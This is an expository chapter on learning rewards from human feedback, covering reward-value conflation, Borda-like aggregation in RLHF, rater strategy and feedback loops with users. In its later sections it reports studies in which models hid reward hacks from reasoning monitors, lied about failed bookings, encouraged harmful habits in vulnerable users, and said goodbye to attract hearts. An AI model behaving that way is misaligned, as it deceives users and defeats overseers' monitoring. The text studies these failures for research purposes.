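The regret model assumes that people know the best course of action from every state, but an owner who has never seen the robot handle a doorstep may not. The model also takes more computation to fit, because $V^*$ depends on the reward function that the algorithm is trying to learn.

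### Mistaking means for ends

People also choose things as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and her choice would be the same either way. The assistant should cook more vegetables if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she doesn't.

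In their terms, the assistant may confuse the reward of a state with its value, meaning the future reward that a person expects from it. They define a learned reward $\hat r$ as conflating the two to degree $\beta$ if, apart from its scale and level, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V^*$$

with $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. This sounds fairly harmless, since states with high value are on the way to something good. Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example that it can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

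Their example could describe a repair robot. It waits for a call, which earns nothing and takes 15 steps on average. It then stands at the customer's door, where it gets a reward of −1 for blocking the entrance. From there it can go in and make the repair for a reward of 20, after which it returns to waiting. A robot that always makes the repair earns 19 in an average cycle of 17 steps, or 1.12 per step. A robot that stays at the door earns −1 per step, and no policy earns less.

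The relative value of a state measures how much better off the robot is there than while waiting. It is 16.8 at the door and 18.9 at the repair. If the learned reward equals this value, a robot that does its job collects (16.8 + 18.9)/17 = 2.1 per step, while one that never leaves the door collects 16.8 per step. The robot therefore stays at the door. With these numbers, a $\beta$ of about 0.13 is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, can cause it if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough.

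Standard reward learning can produce this confusion by itself. Suppose people compare two clips, each showing a single move from the same state, and take into account where each move leads. The starting state's reward cancels because both clips share it, so only the value of the end state can explain the choice. A model that explains choices by summed reward has no term for that value, so it assigns the value to the end state's reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

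Value can be a safe guide if the algorithm uses it as the score $\Phi$ in the bonus $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. The bonus would reward the robot for arriving at the door and penalize it for leaving without making the repair. If the algorithm uses value directly as the reward, the robot receives it again at every step it spends at the door.

The theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to be messier than their definition. They identify two warning signs, which are highly rewarded states that the agent can visit only rarely and states with low reward but high value where it can linger. Clarifying questions from a coding agent fit the second sign fairly well. A rater may prefer a question because the answer will lead to better code. A reward model that scores the question as good in itself will reward every further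 question, including those whose answers change nothing.

### Rewards that fit the same preferences

Even with unlimited data and the correct model of how people choose, several reward functions may fit equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identified the differences between reward functions that various kinds of data cannot reveal. Some of these differences, such as doubling every reward or adding the safe bonus, never change the best policy. Others change it only outside the environment the data came from.

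Suppose a robot can polish a floor, which leaves it shiny 80% of the time and scratched 20% of the time. Its owner prefers polishing to leaving the floor alone, which is worth 0. Two reward functions explain her preference equally well:

| | Shiny floor | Scratched floor | Average in this home | Average where 90% of floors scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function 1 | +1 | −1 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
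| Reward function 2 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.6 | +0.95 |

In the owner's home, the two functions agree on every plan, because polishing averages 0.6 under both. In a home with soft wooden floors, a robot using the first function would leave the floor alone, and a robot using the second would polish it. The owner could tell the two functions apart by comparing a shiny floor with a scratched one, but not by comparing more plans in her own home. Direct comparison works only for outcomes she gets to compare, and a new home may have outcomes that never occur in hers.

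A test can reveal the fault in the learned reward only if it changes how actions lead to outcomes or includes outcomes that the training data left out. An engineer testing the reward in the original home would find nothing wrong with it.

### Which behaviour did the penalty concern?

Praise for a step is at least tied to that step, but a score for a long piece of work may cover hundreds of actions, and the learner has to work out which of them led to it. In GRPO, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, whether it is part of the final code or the reasoning before it.

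Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

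If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of the run, there were 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen what looked like a large improvement while hacking increased.

The engineers wanted fewer shortcuts, but a model could also avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning them in its reasoning. In an invented example, an honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time and a shortcut always passes. A pass adds 1 to the reward, and a detected shortcut subtracts 1. The grader always detects a shortcut that the model mentions in its reasoning, but detects only 30% of shortcuts from the code alone.

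| Behaviour | Average reward if the grader sees the reasoning | Average reward if it sees only the code |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When the grader sees the model's reasoning, the model gains 0.7 in reward by not mentioning a shortcut. The model gains nothing by hiding the shortcut if the grader sees only the code, but it still has an incentive to take it. Honest work earns the most reward only if the grader can detect more than 60% of shortcuts from the code alone.

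Google's comparison fits the claim about concealment. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on reasoning caused the drop in mentions, but it is not evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hack-like solutions, since training against imperfect tests can produce such a rise without any penalty.

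### What instructions in words add

A sentence can settle some questions that a number leaves open. "Good, you're heading for the kitchen" identifies the behaviour that earned the praise. "I only eat vegetables for my health" tells Alice's assistant that they are a means to an end. A program can treat such a sentence $u$ as evidence about the reward function $R$, much as Ho and colleagues' programs treated praise as evidence about a policy:

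$$P(R \mid u) \propto P(u \mid R)\,P(R)$$

A robot can learn about a person's reward function from what she says only if she would have said something else under a different reward function. Suppose the robot's owner says "stay out of the bedroom". She might say this because the baby is asleep or because the carpet is fragile. If she is equally likely to use these words in either case, they don't change the robot's beliefs about her reason. The robot knows to stay out for now, but not whether it may go in once the baby wakes up. Adding "she's asleep" would resolve this, because the owner would say that only if the baby were the reason.

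*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which convey what to do, from descriptions, which convey what is valuable. It shows that instructions work better when the agent has little autonomy, and descriptions when it will have to act independently. For example, someone standing beside a robot can tell it to go left, but someone leaving it alone for a week should explain that the carpet is fragile.

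Instructions can also reveal preferences beyond the immediate request. A traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight" is choosing a flight and probably likes the airline. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that uses both kinds of information. In a flight-booking task, the model inferred people's preferences more accurately than a method that translated their words into an action and then inferred a reward from that action. It was also better at predicting the best choice among new flights.

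That inference can be wrong. The traveller may have picked JetBlue only because it had the one morning departure, and an assistant that books the airline again next month will have mistaken a means for the traveller's goal. The assistant could ask why the traveller chose JetBlue. Otherwise it has to rely on what it knows about why people say such things, and two travellers may use the same words for different reasons.

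Verbal feedback is also imprecise about how much things matter. An owner who says "try to be quiet while I'm working" clearly dislikes noise, but may still want the crumbs gone before lunch. Whether the robot should vacuum at eleven or wait until five depends on how many hours of crumbs the owner would accept to avoid ten minutes of noise, and the owner has probably never thought about that.

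## When people's values conflict

RLHF usually pools comparisons from many raters and fits one reward to all of them, without identifying the raters to the reward model. If the raters want different things, the fitted reward can match nobody's wishes even when every comparison is honest and clear. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that influences a choice but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

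### How fitting a reward becomes an election

For single answers, the summed-reward model of choice described earlier is called the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting it means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context, these rewards rank the options by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The result assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each option its own score.

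To see why, let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and count an option's comparison with itself as half a win. At the best fit, no small change in $r(a)$ can improve the match with the data, which requires

$$\sum_b \operatorname{logistic}\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted rewards predict for $a$, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. The left side rises with $r(a)$, so an option with more wins must have a higher reward.

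Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B to C, and 40% prefer B to C to A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But suppose we score each option by adding the share of raters who prefer it to each of the other two. Then A scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and C scores 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, so B ranks first. The best-fitting rewards give the same ranking, with 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

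| Pair | Raters' choices | Choices predicted by the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The rewards predict the wrong win rate for every pair of options, but the correct total number of wins for each option. Training the policy then magnifies the error. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.31 shifts the odds of B over A from even to about 21 to 1.

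Without C, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, so including C changes the winner even though it is nobody's first choice. If the training system draws both answers in each comparison independently from the same pool, B wins whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. A language model that writes many paraphrases of one poor answer can therefore change which good answer gets the highest reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though an engineer still has to decide which answers count as similar. Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem, because *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, promotes answers in the same Borda order.

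B may be a reasonable winner in this example, because everyone puts it first or second, while 40% of raters put A last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls a similar result counterintuitive, in which Borda picks red although three people in a group of five like blue best. Borda favours widely acceptable options, which may suit someone who wants a compromise but not someone who wants distinctive answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that this kind of averaging produces models that feel like "the safe average". Many developers instead take a majority vote on each pair before training, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat and makes A the winner.

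Real reward models are less flexible than the theorem assumes, because one set of parameters has to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward with a fixed set of features can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them, because getting that pair wrong improves the fit on others. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a reweighted version of the Bradley–Terry loss that prevents this error, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) prevents it by making agreement with unanimous choices a constraint on the fit.

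### How strongly people care

A comparison records which option a person prefers, but not by how much. Suppose 60% of people would each gain 1 unit of welfare if A were chosen over B, and the other 40% would each lose 10. If everyone chooses what is better for them, A wins by 60 to 40, even though it lowers average welfare by 3.4 units (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4).

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

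More comparisons of the same kind can't fix this. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone, while option B is worth 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the other half. B's average value is then higher by 1. In a second population, A is still worth 0, but B is worth 1 to half of the raters and −3 to the rest, so A is better by 1 on average. In both populations, half of the raters choose A and half choose B, so no algorithm can distinguish the two populations using only the raters' choices.

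Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the noise, the Borda order still matches the order by average welfare when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option. In the chatbot example, the distribution differs between options because the value of grant information varies much more between students than the value of most other advice.

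The discussion so far assumes that raters always choose the option they prefer. In practice, people who hardly care often choose the other one, so their choices provide some of the missing information about how much they care. Suppose each person in the 60–40 example follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own gains and losses. Those who gain 1 from A choose it 73% of the time, and those who lose 10 almost never choose it. A then gets only 44% of the choices, and B wins. If the same people were five times as sensitive to differences, A would get almost 60% and win again.

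Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. They put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and let $\beta$ be how decisively people choose. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility it delivers, in the worst possible population. They prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

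$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

if there are many options. At $\beta = 1$, where a person picks the best option over the worst only 73% of the time, the limit is 1.08. At $\beta = 5$, where that figure is 99%, it is 2.53, so the trained policy may deliver only about 40% of the achievable average. Better raters make the guarantee worse because they hesitate less.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit without training a scalar reward. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other allowed policy. In the three-option example, it always chooses A. If three equal groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a two-thirds majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Nash learning then chooses each option a third of the time.

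RLHF's distortion is proven to be at most the square of the limit, or 6.42 at $\beta = 5$, but only if the policy can move any distance from its starting model. If that movement is restricted, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. In an example that Gölz and colleagues construct, raters mostly compare two answers with a third and seldom with each other, so the reward ranks those two badly. The starting model almost never writes the third answer, so the restricted policy has to choose between the two that the reward ranks badly.

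Asking each rater a second question can recover some of the lost information. Suppose everyone in one group is indifferent between A and B, while half of another group firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B. Both groups split 50:50. If asked again, the indifferent raters repeat their first answer half the time, while the committed raters nearly always repeat theirs. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how much they care.

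### Reasons to misreport

A rater who knows how the scores work may do better by lying. In the three-option example, B wins because all of A's supporters truthfully say that B is better than C. If more than a third of them claimed the opposite, B's score would fall below 1.2 and A would win.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study methods that learn a separate reward for each of $k$ raters and then combine them. They show that existing methods are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. With one that maximises average welfare, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something the other raters don't care about. But in the worst case, no strategyproof method can achieve more than $1/k$ of the best possible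 welfare.

Their repair takes the median of the raters' fitted weights, using cautious estimates. If three people give quietness weights of 1, 2 and 9, the average is 4 and the median is 2. If the third person reports 90 instead, the average jumps to 31 and the median stays at 2. Under extra assumptions about which policies are possible, the method leaves raters little to gain from lying, and its result approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. But the median doesn't reflect the difference between 9 and 90 even when the third person is telling the truth.

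*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a milder conclusion about ordinary pooled RLHF. In its setting, a model chooses between pairs of options, in the same mix that the raters saw, with the probabilities its reward predicts. The model's average effect on each person is the same as if it had copied a randomly drawn rater's answer to each pair. If raters also choose without error, lying can't help them, because a false answer about B and C gives the liar a worse result on average for that pair and no gain on any other. The incentive to lie returns when the policy searches for the single highest-scoring answer, as in the three-option example.

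These results describe incentives and do not measure how often people lie. A paid rater who labels a few hundred answers has little reason to lie, but an organised group of users might have one.

### People, aims and instructions

Pooled data can look equally inconsistent for three different reasons, and each calls for a different response.

- Two people disagree. Anna wants the robot to vacuum at noon, while Ben, who works at home, wants silence until five. More data from either won't remove the conflict, so someone has to decide how to treat it.
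- One person has conflicting aims. Ben wants a clean floor as well as silence, but he can say how much noise he would accept for it.
- Raters follow different instructions. One scores answers for helpfulness and another for safety. They might agree completely about which answer a user should see, and recording the instructions with each score would remove the confusion.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the last kind on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some raters were instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Because the original prompts revealed which instruction applied, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The experiment therefore tested a conflict that they had deliberately sharpened.

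Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. When a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, the training loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people agree that $a$ is better, the network can lower the loss by separating the means or shrinking the spreads. If they keep disagreeing about $a$, a wide spread fits better. A second version gives probabilities to ten fixed scores.

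The spread also yields a measure of how much the answers themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

For the first version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. For the ten-score version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively. Because 0.53 indicated a conflict in the first version but not in the ten-score version, an engineer needs to compare an $r^2$ value with others from the same kind of model to interpret it.

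The system can use the spread for safety by judging each answer on a very low percentile of its scores. Suppose a safe refusal has a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a harmful but helpful answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is −1.83, compared with −1.16 for the refusal, so the refusal ranks higher under this rule.

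The researchers tried this on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was not.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
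| Mean and spread, judged by the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, judged by the 1% point | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, judged by the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, judged by the 1% point | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version of DPL preferred the harmful answer in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. The gain comes from the caution, since without it both versions did worse than the standard model. These figures describe the reward models' preferences. The researchers did not train a chatbot with those models.

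Judging answers by their lowest plausible score gives the strongest objection a lot of weight. This makes sense when the objection is that an answer helps someone commit a crime. But on questions about religion, the same rule could suppress any answer that a small group dislikes. Distributional preference learning (DPL) also learns from ordinary comparisons, so it can't learn how strongly people care.

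Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, similarly reduces the reward where raters disagree, and reports up to 93.6% less reward hacking in tests with simulated raters on small grids and simulated robots. The method treats disagreement as a sign that the reward may be wrong. This is reasonable when raters are careless, but Anna and Ben disagree without either being mistaken.

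### Does the reward have to be one number?

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that agents should receive a vector, with a separate reward for each aim. One of their reasons is that a weighted sum can't select every sensible compromise. Suppose a robot has three daily plans, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for cleanliness and quiet. If cleanliness has weight $w$ and quiet has $1-w$, the better of the two extreme plans always scores at least 5, and the balanced plan scores 4. No weights make the balanced plan best, even if the owner would hate a day that failed completely on either aim. (If the owner cares only about averages, the robot can alternate between the extremes and get 5 on both.)

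A vector also makes it easier to change priorities. Say vacuuming now scores (6, −4) and waiting scores (1, 0), where the second number measures quiet. With equal weights, the totals are 2 and 1, so the robot vacuums. When the baby falls asleep and the weight on quiet doubles, the total for vacuuming drops to −2, so the robot waits. A robot that had learned only the totals would have to relearn them. In longer tasks, an action's value depends on what the robot does next, so multi-policy methods learn a set of policies suited to different weights.

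Some goods may be impossible to weigh against each other, which would violate the completeness axiom that scalar rewards depend on. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al.) gives happiness and justice as a possible example.

One argument for using a single number as the reward is that the robot must either vacuum at eleven or not, and either choice settles the trade-off between people's values. A vector of separate rewards only postpones that decision until somebody supplies the weights. Silver, Singh and their co-authors, to whom Vamplew and colleagues are replying, point out that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of aims. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a formal argument for averaging people's utilities, a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If society's choices satisfy the usual axioms for decisions under risk, and society is indifferent between two options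 whenever every individual is, then its preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it doesn't justify RLHF, because RLHF's Borda count isn't a sum of utilities. Having to choose between goods doesn't prove they are comparable, but a system that acts needs some rule for choosing, and a single number is a clear way to express one. The stronger practical objection to scalar rewards is to merging the aims while fitting the reward model, because the mix of raters and sampled answers then sets the weights, and nobody can inspect or change them later.

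### Choosing whom to protect

When people disagree, keeping their rewards separate allows the designer to choose a rule openly. Max-min methods choose the policy that is best for whoever does worst:

$$\max_\pi \min_g U_g(\pi)$$

where $U_g$ is the utility of person or group $g$. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a less extreme rule that maximises average welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum. They show that this is the same as maximising a weighted sum in which the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum get extra weight.

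The table applies several rules to a choice between A and B, where 90% of people gain 1 from A relative to B and the other 10% lose either 5 or 20. It assumes that people choose without error and that the policy fully optimises its objective.

| Rule | Minority loses 5 | Minority loses 20 | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward fitted to comparisons, or Nash learning | Always A | Always A | Each preference counts the same, however strong |
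| Copy a random rater | A 90% of the time | A 90% of the time | Influence should match numbers |
| Highest average | Always A | Always B | A large loss to a few can outweigh small gains to many |
| Highest average, with no one losing more than 2 | A 40% of the time | Always B | Gains can't justify harm beyond a limit |
| Max-min | Always B | Always B | The worst-off come first, whatever it costs the rest |
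| A separate answer for each group | A for the majority, B for the minority | The same | People may get different treatment |

In the fourth row, the minority's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.18 when its loss is 5. At that weight, its loss from A balances the majority's gain, and the limit of 2 determines how often the policy can choose A. The rules that use welfare require the sizes of the gains and losses, which single comparisons don't reveal. Max-min also gives each group a reason to exaggerate its losses, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, isn't strategyproof.

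Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several rules on preferences about chatbot answers, which they estimated from the choices of 2,387 people. Maximising average welfare, pooled RLHF and copying a random rater all left some people worse off than a model that chose at random. Setting a minimum level of welfare removed the harm beyond the chosen limit but lowered average welfare, mostly because it protected a small number of people with unusual preferences. A designer has to decide whether the rule is meant to protect these people or whether they are outliers who should not dominate it. The researchers leave open who should make such choices.

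Giving groups different answers avoids much of the conflict. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) handles groups that overlap, such as parents and people who work from home. With $K$ groups, training a separate policy for every combination could require up to $2^K$ policies. The paper's algorithm instead keeps one mix of answers per group, blends the mixes of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates each of those mixes after the user's comparison. For every group at once, it matches the best worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population.

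The test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and each person's ratings were converted into a single comparison for training. The measure was the distortion for the worst-served of six groups. A distortion of 1 means that the group did as well as it would have with its own best fixed mix.

| Policy | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Blend of group policies | 1.08 |
| The same algorithm with one policy for everyone | 1.25 |
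| Nash learning | 1.28 |
| Coffee served at random | 1.12 |

Both policies trained for the whole population raised average welfare but served the worst-off group worse than random coffee did. All policies had to stay fairly close to random serving, so the differences might be larger without that limit. In a second test, on answers to a science question, the blend scored 1.07 and Nash learning 1.36, but a language model playing different personas supplied those ratings.

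This approach protects only the groups that someone thought to list. The admissions chatbot would need to know, or ask, which students have low incomes. The approach also requires an output that can differ from person to person. That isn't possible when Anna and Ben share one robot and one floor, or when a hospital has one kidney and groups disagree about which patient should get it.

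## When the system changes the people who rate it

Anna and Ben disagree about noise, but the robot doesn't change what either of them wants. A chatbot can change the beliefs, moods and habits of someone who talks to it every day, and that person may also rate it. The chatbot can then earn higher ratings by giving better answers or by making its users rate more generously.

When the source of reward is fixed, as with the rules of chess or a suite of software tests, a policy can't raise its reward by changing that source. It may exploit a gap in the tests, but doing so doesn't widen the gap. When users supply the reward, their standards can change during training.

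### A reward that depends on the user's state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the user to the MDP. Let $z_t$ be the user's state at step $t$, meaning anything about the user that affects their ratings, such as beliefs, mood or preferences. Then

$$r_t = R_{z_t}(s_t, a_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_t, z_t, a_t)$$

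The action appears in both expressions. It earns a rating now, and it affects what kind of person will rate the next action.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one earns −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later one earns +100. If leaving him alone earns 0, the total after $n$ recommendations is $100(n-2)$, which is positive from the third onwards. With an endless series and a discount factor $\gamma$, converting Bob earns more than leaving him alone whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. Ordinary Q-learning can find this plan. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for users who can switch irreversibly from one of two states to the other. If the best long-run average rating is higher after the switch than without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead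 will cause the switch.

An engineer could give the reward a fixed meaning again by including $z$ in the state of an ordinary MDP, but that wouldn't settle whether the converted Bob's ratings should count.

A chart of average ratings hides the difference between serving people and changing them. The average is

$$\sum_z d_\pi(z)\,\bar R_\pi(z)$$

where $d_\pi(z)$ is the share of ratings that come from users in state $z$ under policy $\pi$, and $\bar R_\pi(z)$ is how those users rate it on average. Suppose half the raters are critical and approve of 40% of answers, while the other half are easily pleased and approve of 80%. The average is 60%. Better answers could raise the two rates to 50% and 90%, for an average of 70%. The same answers would also average 70% if three-quarters of the raters were easily pleased.

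The mix of raters can shift without anyone changing their mind. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them and stopped conversing with it, using it only for practical tasks. Once they stop, the ratings of its conversation come from people who mind flattery less.

### Hearts as a reward

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts as a reward. They chose hearts because they are clearly positive, plentiful enough in Meta's traffic, and correlated with retention. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for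 thumbs-up ratings. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both send hearts and come back.

Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict whether a response would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. The model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the team considered it useful mainly for tone.

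They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, and differed only in the weight on hearts. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
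| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The models trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye and repeated it on every following turn. People often leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. Rewarding hearts therefore taught the model to say goodbye even to users who weren't leaving.

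However, the farewells explain little of the gain. If the added ones also attracted hearts at twice the usual rate, an extra 2.1% of messages with "bye" would raise hearts per message by about 2%, while the total increase was 28%. Most of the increase must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the warmer tone, since the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A filter for "bye" would remove the farewells but leave most of the increase. Shorter conversations could also contribute, because the rate is measured per message. For example, a conversation with one heart has a rate of 10% if it lasts ten messages and 12.5% if it lasts eight.

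Because Meta assigned users to versions at random, the test is good evidence that the training caused the extra hearts. The evidence is weaker for the moderate version, whose 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 18.7%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many. The test cannot show how much of the increase came from serving users better and how much from making them more inclined to send hearts. The 16% drop in helpfulness is evidence against better service, but that score reflects expert annotators' standards, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators don't represent ordinary users. A lonely user, for example, may reasonably prefer a warm reply to a thorough one.

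### Finding the vulnerable 2%

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model might do to get good ratings. The study used simulated users because repeated training on real people would have been expensive and, on these topics, ethically doubtful. One language model played the users and rated the replies. Another, a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, wrote the replies and was then trained on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and the cycle repeated.

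Within a few rounds the model had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted approval for habits such as drug abuse.
- When a booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through, since users couldn't see the error.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. The simulation gave users who went ahead a pleasant experience, and they then rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
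- On political questions, it agreed with users however extreme their views.

The undecided users match Bob most closely, because the advice changed what they did, and that changed their ratings. The booking lie affected ratings by changing what users believed. In the therapy setting, the model mostly exploited a weakness that users already had.

Few real users would reward such therapy, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that they rated harmful encouragement highly. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Suppose independent users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and never of harmful encouragement, while vulnerable users approve of honest advice 30% of the time and always of harmful encouragement. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets the most approval by giving harmful encouragement only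 to the vulnerable users.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 2.0% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 80.4% |

A language model can answer differently depending on what a user has written, so the honest majority's ratings mainly reinforce honest answers in conversations like their own and don't protect the minority. In an A/B test, targeting the minority would appear as a modest gain of 1.4 points.

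Two repairs had mixed results. Adding standard safety data hardly reduced the harmful therapy answers, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, yet it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement). The researchers also used a judge model to remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about completed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful.

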